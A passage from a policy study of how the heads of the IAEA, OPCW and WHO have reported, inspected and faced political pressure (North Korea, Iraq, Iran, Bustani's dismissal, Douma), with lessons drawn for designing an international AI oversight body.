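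A special inspection still requires the state to let inspectors in. If it refuses, the head can ask the Board to decide that access is "essential and urgent", and that decision turns the request into a legal demand. North Korea refused because, it said, the sites were military. The Board met in closed session, looked at the photographs and endorsed Blix's request on 25 February without a vote. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Blix replied that the safeguards agreement remained in force until a withdrawal took effect. A week later he warned that he would have to report non-compliance if his inspectors still had no access by the end of the month.

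On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council voted thirteen to none on 11 May, with China and Pakistan abstaining, according to a United Nations chronology. Its resolution asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing from the treaty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June after talks with the United States, but did not let inspectors sample the two sites. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

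The agency went from the formal request to the referral in only 51 days. But that request came about seven months after the first discrepancies, and Blix's patience in those months gave North Korea time to bury the second site. It also gave him a record of polite requests and evasive answers so complete that the Board, which included China, twice backed him without a vote.

On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had broken its agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. It did not accuse North Korea of building a bomb. That November, Blix stressed that the agency "has not asserted" any diversion to weapons (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The head of an agency can raise an alarm in this form without proving what a government intends. But a hurried or hostile reader can take a statement that something has not been ruled out to mean that it is probably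 true.

How much a refusal should worry the Board depends on how likely an innocent state would be to refuse too. Suppose the Board thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a secret weapons programme, and that a state with one would turn inspectors away nine times in ten. If an innocent state would do so only one time in ten, a refusal raises the probability to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 per cent.

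But if an innocent state would refuse six times in ten, perhaps because it fears that inspectors will reveal targets to an enemy, the same refusal raises the probability to only 27 per cent. Iran has refused access to several sites since foreign air forces bombed them, so its refusals are weaker evidence than North Korea's were. The head of an AI body would face the same difficulty if a company refused to open its training records, since the company might be hiding a dangerous model or merely protecting trade secrets.

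### Iraq in 1998 and 2003

In Iraq the inspectors reported to the Security Council itself, which had ordered the country to disarm after the Gulf War of 1991. Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, led the UN Special Commission, which dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA was responsible for nuclear inspections. In November 1998 Iraq promised full cooperation to avert American and British air strikes. On 15 December Butler reported that many inspections had gone smoothly, but that Iraq had blocked some and withheld documents. He concluded that his commission could not do its disarmament work. ElBaradei reported at the same time that Iraq had cooperated adequately on nuclear matters.

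Butler then withdrew his inspectors after a warning from the American ambassador, without asking the Council. The bombing began on 16 December, while the Council was discussing the two reports, and Washington and London cited Butler's report. Russia accused him of writing it to suit the United States, which he denied. The commission's inspectors never returned, and Iraq had no weapons inspections under the Council's orders for almost four years.

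The two governments had already said that they would strike if Iraq failed to cooperate, and Butler concluded that it had failed. His conclusion imposed no legal obligation, but whatever his motives, in practice it worked as a formal finding that carried a military penalty. A head who knows of such a threat cannot treat a general verdict on cooperation as a neutral summary. Butler could have listed the incidents and left the Council to decide whether they amounted to a failure to cooperate, although the Council expected its inspectors to give an overall judgment.

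Blix and ElBaradei reported to the Council under a similar threat in early 2003. Blix now headed the commission that had replaced Butler's. On 27 January he said that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and listed stocks of nerve agent and anthrax that it had not accounted for. American officials quoted him with approval. On 14 February he warned the Council not to conclude from missing records that weapons existed. On 7 March he estimated that the remaining work would take months.

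ElBaradei was more definite because his evidence was better. He told the Council that he had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. American officials also said Iraq had bought high-strength aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. According to Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA's credibility*, the tubes were the only physical evidence they could produce, and the agency rejected the American explanation for them. The United States and Britain still invaded on 20 March. Extensive searches afterwards found no active weapons of mass destruction programme.

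Careful wording did not prevent that war, but it denied the invading governments an inspector's verdict in their favour, and may have been one reason they could not get the Council to authorise the invasion. Blix's January speech also shows how little control heads have over how others quote them. He qualified the speech within three weeks, but by then its harshest lines were already part of the case for war.

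### Iran in 2025

The Board set the subject and timing of Grossi's most disputed report, leaving him discretion over what to conclude and what to emphasise. On 21 November 2024 it asked him for "a comprehensive and updated assessment" of whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, to be delivered by spring at the latest. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025).

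In 2019 and 2020 inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places in Iran that it had never declared. In a statement to the Board on 9 June (IAEA, 2025), Grossi said that Iran had either not answered the agency's questions about them or given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to clean up the sites. The agency concluded that the sites had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme", which lasted until the early 2000s. It could not tell whether the material was still missing from Iran's accounts. But in its report of 31 May the agency also found "no credible indications" that such a programme was still going on, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* pointed out.

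Grossi also raised Iran's rapid accumulation of enriched uranium, which involved no secret site. He called it a "serious concern" and urged a diplomatic solution. Enriching uranium increases the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, and bombs generally use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. According to Al Jazeera, Israel did not use the Board's resolution to justify its attack, though its foreign ministry called the resolution "a necessary and overdue step". US Vice-President JD Vance cited the finding in arguing for military action.

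Within a week of the first strikes, Grossi told CNN that the report "could hardly be a basis for military action" (quoted in News Sniffer's *UN watchdog report 'hardly' justification for attack on Iran*). He added that military action was a political decision that had nothing to do with the agency's findings. In another CNN interview, he said that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon" (quoted in *IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons*, 2025).

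An attack of that size takes a long time to plan, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it. The vote may have affected the date, and it gave the attack's defenders something to quote. The May report already contained the substance of Grossi's reassurance about the present, so the reassurance was not an afterthought, but he might have made it more prominent. A head who expects governments to use a report to argue for war can open it with what the evidence does not show, and repeat this in every public statement.

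When a second American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Grossi promptly told CNN that the agency had never had information about a "structured, systematic program to build" a nuclear weapon, as Public TV reported in early March. In an interview on 18 March, FRONTLINE's *Rafael Grossi* (2026), he was asked about President Trump's assertion that Iran had been on the verge of a bomb, and declined to comment on what presidents say. He said the agency could have no evidence about places it could not enter, and refused to guess what Iran was doing at a mountain site near its Natanz plant before inspecting it.

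### Iran's charge of bias

Iran had objected to the May report before the Board voted. The agency sent all members Iran's reply of 3 June, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran complained that the assessment relied on documents from Israel, which it called a hostile state outside the NPT and accused of sabotage and of assassinating Iranian scientists. It added that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past activities in December 2015, and that several allegations in the report were new to Iran.

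The complaint that Iran had not heard some of the allegations before is fair, if accurate. These included claims about a uranium metal disc, devices for producing neutrons and cylinders of uranium gas. The Statute gives a government no right to see a draft, and Iran could answer only after the report had gone to the Board. A duty to show the government each allegation first would correct some errors and do little harm when the events are twenty years old, but at an active site it would give a guilty government time to remove evidence.

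Iran's argument that the Board closed the file in 2015 is weaker, because inspectors collected the uranium particles years later, and new physical evidence is a good reason to reopen a question. Iran attributes the particles to sabotage. It has a stronger objection about two of the report's four sites, which it says the agency no longer counted as outstanding. Including them made the history more complete but also made the list of suspicions look longer.

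Iran objected to the words "serious concern", arguing that the Director General has "neither the right nor even the obligation" to describe a lawful activity as one of concern. No treaty forbids enrichment to 60 per cent under inspection. Taken literally, Iran's argument would limit him to reporting breaches. But a large stock of uranium close to weapons grade shortens the time a government would need to build a bomb, and members can hardly judge the danger if he leaves the stock out of his reports. The founders of an AI body should expect the same dispute, because a company could train a very dangerous model without breaking a rule. They could settle it in advance by stating in the treaty that the head may report lawful activities that create serious risks.

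Iranian officials also attacked Grossi's motives. On 1 June 2025, Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi wanted to become UN Secretary-General and was seeking support from a few countries, according to Al Jazeera. Okaz reported that, after the bombing, an Iranian spokesman accused him of betraying the non-proliferation regime and making the agency a partner in aggression. The Board praised Grossi's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" in its resolution of 12 June (IAEA, 2025), but that praise came from the majority whose case the report had strengthened.

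Iran also faulted Grossi for failing to condemn the attacks. He told the Board on 23 June 2025 that the conflict risked "collapsing the global nuclear non-proliferation regime" (IAEA, 2025). He was warning about the consequences for inspections and did not blame Israel or the United States, which Iran wanted him to do.

### Evidence from intelligence services

The agency has no spies and depends on states for much of what it learns about secret sites. Article VIII of the Statute asks each member to provide whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". A government can therefore, without lying, share evidence that incriminates a rival and withhold evidence that clears it.

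The best protection is for the agency to have evidence of its own. In North Korea the inspectors' samples had already revealed a discrepancy when American photographs helped Blix decide what to ask for, so his case did not depend on the photographs alone. In Iran the particles came from the inspectors' own samples, but other parts of the report relied more heavily on outside material. Iran disputes, for example, the authenticity of photographs said to show neutron detectors at the Marivan site. The Niger documents show the danger of not checking outside material. American leaders had already used the uranium story in public when the agency's experts exposed the forgery.

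It would be reasonable to let the head ask questions or request a visit on the basis of a government's tip, but to require independent evidence before an official finding. However, a state could then escape a finding by keeping inspectors out. The Board avoided this problem in 1993 by treating North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors as a breach in itself, without settling whether the country had hidden anything.

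Information can also leak the other way. In early 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used the UN Special Commission's work in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi leadership. Eslami made a related accusation about the agency in November 2025. He said that information about the first plant the attackers hit, which made fuel for a research reactor, "was held only by the IAEA", according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* (2025). Foreign intelligence services watch such plants closely, so the accusation is hard to test. The Statute forbids the Director General and his staff to disclose confidential information, but that rule helps little if an inspected state no longer believes they obey it. AI companies would have at least as much reason to worry, because their most valuable secrets fit on a few disks.

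### Pressure on the Director General

The United States tried to stop ElBaradei from getting a third term in 2005. The Bush administration resented his reports on Iraq and thought him too soft on Iran. In public it argued that heads of international agencies should serve no more than two terms. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that American officials were also searching intercepts of dozens of his phone calls with Iranian diplomats for material against him. The administration asked Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, about replacing him, but Downer would not stand.

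No other government publicly joined the campaign. ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him by consensus a few days later. That October he and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize. The voting rules helped him, because the Board has in practice required a two-thirds majority for the appointment, and his opponents therefore needed twelve of its 35 votes to block him. If the decision had been the Security Council's, the United States could have vetoed him alone.

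A single term of the kind Ivonne Baki proposed for the UN Secretary-General would prevent such contests over reappointment, but it would not stop states under inspection from applying pressure in other ways. Iran cancelled its acceptance of several experienced inspectors from European countries, as its safeguards agreement allows. The May report criticised this for weakening inspections. Iran answered that 125 other inspectors remained and that the agency had carried out 493 inspections there in 2024, but those figures don't show whether the most knowledgeable inspectors have gone.

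Grossi also exposed himself to pressure by joining the last two rounds of talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva before the attack of February 2026. His technical knowledge was useful because inspectors would have to verify any agreement. But a mediator tries to keep the goodwill of both governments, and the head of the agency may have to sacrifice that goodwill when he reports on one of them. He has a reason to hold back an unwelcome conclusion while the talks are going well, and if they fail, the government that feels wronged may see him as part of the other side.

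### Inspection after the wars with Iran

Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 25 June 2025, soon after the first war. The law banned new surveillance cameras, inspectors' visits and reports to the agency, according to the Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA*, and by early July the inspectors had left. That September, Grossi and Iran agreed on how inspectors might return. The agreement had no timetable, as Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) noted, and it broke down before the end of the year. Inspectors did return to sites that had not been bombed, but never to the enrichment plants.

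The second war made little difference to what the agency could report, because the agency had already lost sight of the most important material. On 4 June 2026, after three months of fighting, Grossi sent members an assessment with no major changes, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the strikes of June 2025, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of this uranium remain at one site.

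The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. One member could not vote because it owed the agency too much money, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but fifteen months had passed since the finding. According to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), the Board had postponed the referral three times.

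The governments behind the finding had been open about the delay. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), they acknowledged that the Statute required the Board to report to the Council, and hoped that Iran would change course before it did. In effect, they used a required report as leverage, which they could do because the Statute sets no deadline. In 1993, by contrast, the Board made its finding on North Korea and reported it to the Council in the same resolution. An AI treaty that requires its governing body to pass on a finding would need to set a deadline in days.

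The referral has been unlikely to lead to action by the Security Council. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), and both can veto any measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

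In his report of 13 November, Grossi suggested "incremental steps" that might let inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. During the period the report covered, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, in September. The agency could not conclude that Iran had diverted no material; the Board had used nearly the same wording about North Korea 33 years earlier. On 15 November, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not see the damaged plants until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions had been met. On 18 November, Grossi told the Board that the agency had been unable to follow Iran's stocks of enriched uranium for about eighteen months, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported.

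## The head of the chemical weapons body: inspections, investigations and a dismissal

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives governments less freedom to turn inspectors away than the nuclear agency's rules do. The Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and 193 states belong to it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague in 1997, checks that they comply. Its full assembly is the Conference of the States Parties, its board is a 41-member Executive Council, and a Director-General leads its Technical Secretariat.

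The Conference appoints the Director-General on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. No state has a veto, but the Council needs 28 votes, two thirds of all its members, to decide a matter of substance. In 2025 eleven candidates competed, and the Council held ten straw polls before it agreed on Sabrina Dallafior Matter, a Swiss diplomat (Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, 2025). Dallafior took office in July 2026.

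### The duty to report unresolved doubts

Paragraph 40 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* requires the Secretariat to inform the Council of "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" that it noticed during its verification work and could not clear up with the state concerned. The head of the OPCW must therefore pass on unresolved doubts, whereas the head of the nuclear agency must pass on a report of non-compliance. This lets members hear of a problem without OPCW staff first having to accuse anyone of breaking the treaty.

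The duty covers only what the Secretariat learns through verification, so a newspaper story or a tip from an intelligence service does not trigger it. The Convention also sets no deadline after which consultations with the state count as having failed, so a head who wants to avoid a quarrel can keep consulting for years. An AI treaty could copy the low threshold but automatically refer any discrepancy still unresolved after, say, thirty days to the governing body.

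After receiving the report, the Council consults the state and can ask it to correct the problem within a set time. In cases of "particular gravity and urgency", the Council takes the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Director-General cannot take a matter to the UN alone, and cannot call a special session of the Conference. A special session requires a decision by the Conference, a request from the Council, or a request from one member supported by a third of the others.

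### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, which the other member cannot refuse. The accusing state sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, picks the inspectors and notifies the accused state at least 12 hours before they arrive. The Director-General has no authority to judge whether the suspicion is reasonable, and the instructions to the inspectors must match the request.

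The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes three quarters of all the members:

41 × 3/4 = 30.75, so 31 votes.

Eleven members can therefore save an inspection by withholding their votes. Neither the accusing nor the accused state may take part. If both sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote. The threshold is a share of "all its members", so it presumably stays at 31, and nine withheld votes would then be enough. An inspection also goes ahead if the Council can't meet in time, because a vote is needed to block it. The nuclear test-ban treaty instead requires a vote to approve an inspection.

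No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused other members of breaking the Convention and Cuba has accused the United States of breaches at Guantánamo Bay. One deterrent is that the accuser must act openly and hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal a spy or a satellite's capabilities. It must also expect a request in return to inspect its own military sites. If the Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

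An inspection that finds nothing is another risk for the accuser. The accused state may shield sensitive equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. The inspection itself may last 84 hours. Suppose the accuser thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a hidden stockpile, and that inspectors would miss a real one half the time. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to

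(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 43 per cent.

The accuser would still have good reason for suspicion, but most other governments would regard the matter as closed.

States also have less confrontational choices. They can ask a government for an explanation, which it must give within ten days, or let the Director-General send a mission with the government's consent. Some have used force, as when the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria in April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. An inspection would have tested the intelligence about those sites, although Syria would have had several days to empty them.

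The drafters made challenge inspections very hard to stop but left governments to start them. Viscount Cranborne's point that small countries in the 1930s were reluctant to accuse a neighbour also applies to large countries. The founders of an AI body could let its head request an inspection. That would make the head somewhat less neutral, so it would be fair to let a smaller majority of the governing body stop an inspection that the head had requested.

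### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in May 1997. Three years later the Conference renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early and with American support, for a term ending in May 2005. In late January 2002 the United States began trying to remove him. Brugger reported in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (2002) that the United States, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea first asked Brazil to arrange his departure. When that failed, the American representative asked Bustani to resign, and he refused.

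The United States presented its case against Bustani as one of bad management. It blamed him for a financial crisis that had cut that year's inspections to 55 per cent of those planned, and said that he treated the Council with contempt. An American official told Brugger that the final provocation was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee. The United States also alleged that Bustani had threatened punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries whose governments had complained to him about money and verification. If he did, it was a grave abuse and a good reason not to let one person alone choose which sites to inspect.

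The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, presented the most embarrassing evidence in his *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (Mahley, 2002), delivered at a special session of the Conference on 21 April. On 5 April Bustani had written to the foreign ministers of all 145 members that no head should depend on the "whims" of a few large contributors. According to Mahley, Bustani privately offered that same day to appoint an American deputy, "freely chosen by the United States", if the session could be avoided. The offer undermined Bustani's claim to independence. It also showed that a threat of dismissal can sway an official who had until then resisted such requests.

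In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani attributed the crisis to three years of inadequate budgets and said that the external auditor had found nothing wrong with the 2001 accounts. He believed he had offended Washington by treating all members alike, because he had refused to give one member copies of every inspection report and had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country. He said he had offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but his critics had rejected it. Mahley conceded that the money troubles were "not solely" Bustani's doing, but without an inquiry nobody could say how far Bustani was to blame.

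Bustani had also tried to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have meant OPCW inspections there. John Bolton, the American under-secretary of state, led the campaign to remove him. According to the Sun Journal, a former deputy to Bolton later said that Bolton wanted Bustani out particularly because he was trying to send inspectors to Baghdad. This was plausibly one of several motives, since the published American complaints included Bustani's offers of inspectors for Iraq. It is much less likely that Bustani could have prevented the war, since Hans Blix's inspections did not.

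The Convention sets out how members appoint a Director-General but has no provision for dismissing one. The OPCW's Legal Adviser concluded that members could not end Bustani's term early. Bustani circulated this opinion as the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General Forwarding the Legal Adviser’s Opinion* (2002). The United States and 24 co-sponsors relied instead on the Conference's right to consider any matter within the scope of the Convention. Their draft, the OPCW's *Draft Decision Under Item Three of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), gave one reason for the dismissal, "lack of confidence".

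Members voted twice in five weeks on whether Bustani should stay in office. The Council's motion only called on him to resign, while the Conference's decision dismissed him immediately. The figures for the second vote come from the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002).

| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Result | Result under the other body's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
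| Executive Council, 21 March | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28 (two thirds of all 41 members) | Failed | Passes, with 15 needed |
| Conference, 22 April | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37 (two thirds of votes for and against) | Passed | Fails, with 97 needed |

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against in the Council, but it does not count in the Conference. Bustani therefore survived the Council's vote but was dismissed by the Conference, where a third of the membership voted for the motion. Most of those present did not support the motion in either vote.

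Money probably influenced the result. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget and had hinted that it would withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed, an OPCW official told Brugger. Bustani said the unpaid part was six million euros and asked the members whether the organisation's independence was "this cheap". Governments that disliked the campaign could abstain without offending Washington, and 43 did, including France. Gee, the deputy Bustani had tried to remove, ran the OPCW until Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina took over in July.

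### The tribunal's judgment

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that a Director-General was not a member of staff and that the Conference had made a political decision, which no employment court could review. The Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that the Director-General is an international civil servant like the rest of the staff, and that ending the appointment early was an administrative decision "even if it is based on political considerations".

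The judges found nothing wrong with how members had called the special session, and accepted that the Conference had broad powers. They objected that its reasons for dismissing Bustani were "extremely vague" and that he had no procedural protection. He had answered the charges, but only before the governments that were about to vote on them. The judges reasoned that a fixed term helps protect a head's independence. If the body that appoints the head could end the term whenever it liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". The judges did not rule out dismissal for grave misconduct, but accused officials would first need a proper chance to defend themselves before an independent and impartial body.

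The tribunal set aside Bustani's dismissal. He had not asked for his job back, but the tribunal ordered the OPCW to pay him his salary and most allowances up to May 2005, less what it had already paid him when he left. He had asked for a million euros for moral injury, to spend on OPCW aid to developing countries. The tribunal awarded him 50,000 euros, plus 5,000 in costs.

The judgment came nearly fifteen months after the vote, and the organisation had to pay, not the government that had led the campaign. A state that wants to remove a head might find that outcome acceptable. To protect the office as well as the person who held it, a court would have to rule before the dismissal took effect, perhaps within a few weeks and with the head suspended in the meantime.

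The judges' reasoning fits an ordinary employee better than it fits a Director-General. *Casenote*, a commentary on the case, points out that the head of an organisation is both an employee and something more. Members may have good grounds to lose confidence in a head who has committed no misconduct, for example one who repeatedly misjudges evidence. Under the judgment, they would apparently have to wait for the term to end. That might be tolerable for an official who mostly reports, but not for one who can halt an AI company's work. A recall clause like those in some draft AI treaties could cover such cases. It should require written reasons, a hearing and a majority of all the members. The 48 votes to dismiss Bustani fell short of such a majority.

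The OPCW's members never added a provision on removing the head. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002), which they adopted three months after the dismissal, let the head resign on six months' notice but do not mention removal. The Conference applied the same terms to Dallafior in *Appointment of the Next Director-General* (2025). Her protection against a vote to dismiss her therefore rests on a court judgment and on governments' willingness to respect it.

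### The Syria mission of 2014

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by Asharq Al-Awsat's count. The government of Bashar al-Assad declared its chemical weapons and handed them over for destruction. In April 2014, reports of chlorine attacks came from villages in the north. Chlorine has many lawful uses, so members may own it, but using it as a weapon breaks the Convention.

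States could have requested a challenge inspection, or an investigation as part of a request for help after an attack, but none did. On 29 April the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Council that he was creating a fact-finding mission himself, as the OPCW (2014) announced. No article of the Convention expressly gives the head this power. Üzümcü relied on a general authority to uphold the Convention's purpose, much as Dag Hammarskjöld had interpreted Article 99 as including a right to make inquiries. The International Peace Institute (2017) lists investigations begun within the organisation alongside the two kinds that states can start, and notes that the OPCW can deploy a team in under 24 hours.

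Üzümcü had first obtained Syria's agreement, and every delegation that spoke in the Council supported him. He did not need a state to make an accusation, as a challenge inspection requires, or 28 votes in the Council. But his inspectors could go only where Syria let them in and somebody could protect them. On 27 May a bomb hit their convoy on its way to one of the villages, and gunmen briefly held some of the team. The mission then relied mainly on interviews with witnesses outside the country.

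In September the fact-finding mission concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that chlorine had been used systematically and repeatedly in three villages, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council Discusses Findings of Fact-Finding Mission* (2014). Early the next year the Council asked Üzümcü to keep it informed of the mission's progress, in a decision that the UN Security Council (2015) circulated. By making this request, the Council accepted a power that it had never granted. A head can extend the powers of the office in this way while members agree about the case, but the precedent is less secure if a powerful member objects in a later case.

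### The power to name perpetrators

The mission could say whether an attack had taken place but not who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council set up a separate team, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, the team confirmed most of the mission's findings, corrected some and usually blamed Syrian forces. In November 2017, after the team had blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed its renewal.

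Supporters of the work moved it to a body where no country has a veto. Britain and 11 other countries asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference, and more than 64 backed the request, as Sanders-Zakre reported in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018). On 27 June 2018 the Conference told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The decision needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, which was 71, under the same rule used to remove Bustani. Russia argued that the Convention gave the OPCW no such role and that only the Security Council could assign blame.

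The new investigators may take up only those attacks in Syria that the fact-finding mission has confirmed or thinks likely and that the earlier joint team did not report on. Outside Syria, the Director-General may help to identify perpetrators only if the state where the attack happened asks. The OPCW is not a court, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss becomes first woman to head chemical weapons body*, but governments use its findings when they prepare sanctions. The investigators look for "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court's.

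Such a finding can also have consequences inside the organisation. In April 2020 the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. HSToday reported that the Council then voted to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its voting rights, the first time it had done this to a member. Because the Director-General's staff established the facts and the members chose the penalty, the Director-General was protected from the charge of being both accuser and judge. But the sanction was mild and came four years after the attacks.

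### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 an attack on rebel-held Douma killed more than forty people. At the OPCW Council's meeting on 16 April, every delegation that spoke supported sending the fact-finding mission, according to the OPCW (2018). Syrian and Russian forces had taken the town by then, and inspectors did not reach the first site until 21 April, two weeks after the attack. They examined two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and the other on a bed beneath a hole in the ceiling. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Its experts thought the cylinders could have fallen from a height. Only the government had aircraft over Douma, so readers could infer that it was responsible.

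Two months later an internal assessment leaked. In it Ian Henderson, a veteran OPCW inspector, judged it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand, which would mean that rebels had staged the scene. A second inspector, who had helped draft an interim report in 2018, complained that managers had rewritten it misleadingly and left out how low the levels of chlorine compounds in the samples were. Toxicologists consulted by the team had also doubted that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms. Critics of the report, including Bustani, accused the organisation of suppressing evidence to justify the bombing. Russia proposed in October 2020 that Bustani brief the Security Council, but too few members agreed to hear him.

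Fernando Arias, who had succeeded Üzümcü in July 2018, stood by the report. He ordered an inquiry into the leak. Its results, published in February 2020, dealt largely with the two men's roles. Arias said that they had played only a limited part in the work, and that the mission had done most of its analysis in the months after the second inspector left the organisation. Three outside experts had studied the cylinders separately and reached compatible conclusions.

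That reply explained why the inspectors might have been wrong, but it did not show where Henderson's calculations went wrong. The investigators who name perpetrators answered the critics more fully in January 2023, when they reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. They also tested the theory that the attack was staged and found no evidence for it. On the evidence now public, the official account is much stronger, since anyone who claims the scene was staged has to explain dozens of bodies as well as two cylinders.

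The critics still exposed a weakness in the process. The mission and the investigators who later supported it both answered to Arias, whereas the joint team that Russia ended in 2017 had been a partly outside check on the mission's work. Arias could have published Henderson's assessment in 2019 alongside a technical rebuttal so that readers could compare them. Specialists testing an AI model will disagree about what its behaviour means at least as often as chemical weapons inspectors do about their evidence. Requiring the head of an AI oversight body to attach signed dissents to any formal finding would make it harder for the head to suppress them and for a hostile government to claim that this had happened.

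Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government opened sites that inspectors had never seen. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects there were about a hundred more, according to AP (2026). In May 2026 the organisation announced it had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July its Council restored Syria's voting rights. A Syrian minister told the Conference in November that the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages on the old programme, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. If those pages include air force records from April 2018, they may settle the argument over Douma.

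## The head of the World Health Organization: declaring an emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". Experts give advice, but the Director-General may reject it. At the nuclear and chemical weapons bodies, by contrast, the head reports what inspectors learn, and the members decide whether a state has broken the rules. Governments probably tolerate the WHO head making a formal finding alone because he or she is describing an event, not accusing anyone of a breach.

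The World Health Assembly, WHO's full assembly, appoints the head for five years, renewable once, from candidates nominated by a 34-member Executive Board. No state has a veto. Under the head's contract, the Assembly can end the term early for reasons of exceptional gravity, but only if the Board proposes it, and only after hearing the head and giving six months' notice. José Bustani had no such protection as head of the chemical weapons body.

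### From a rumour to a declaration

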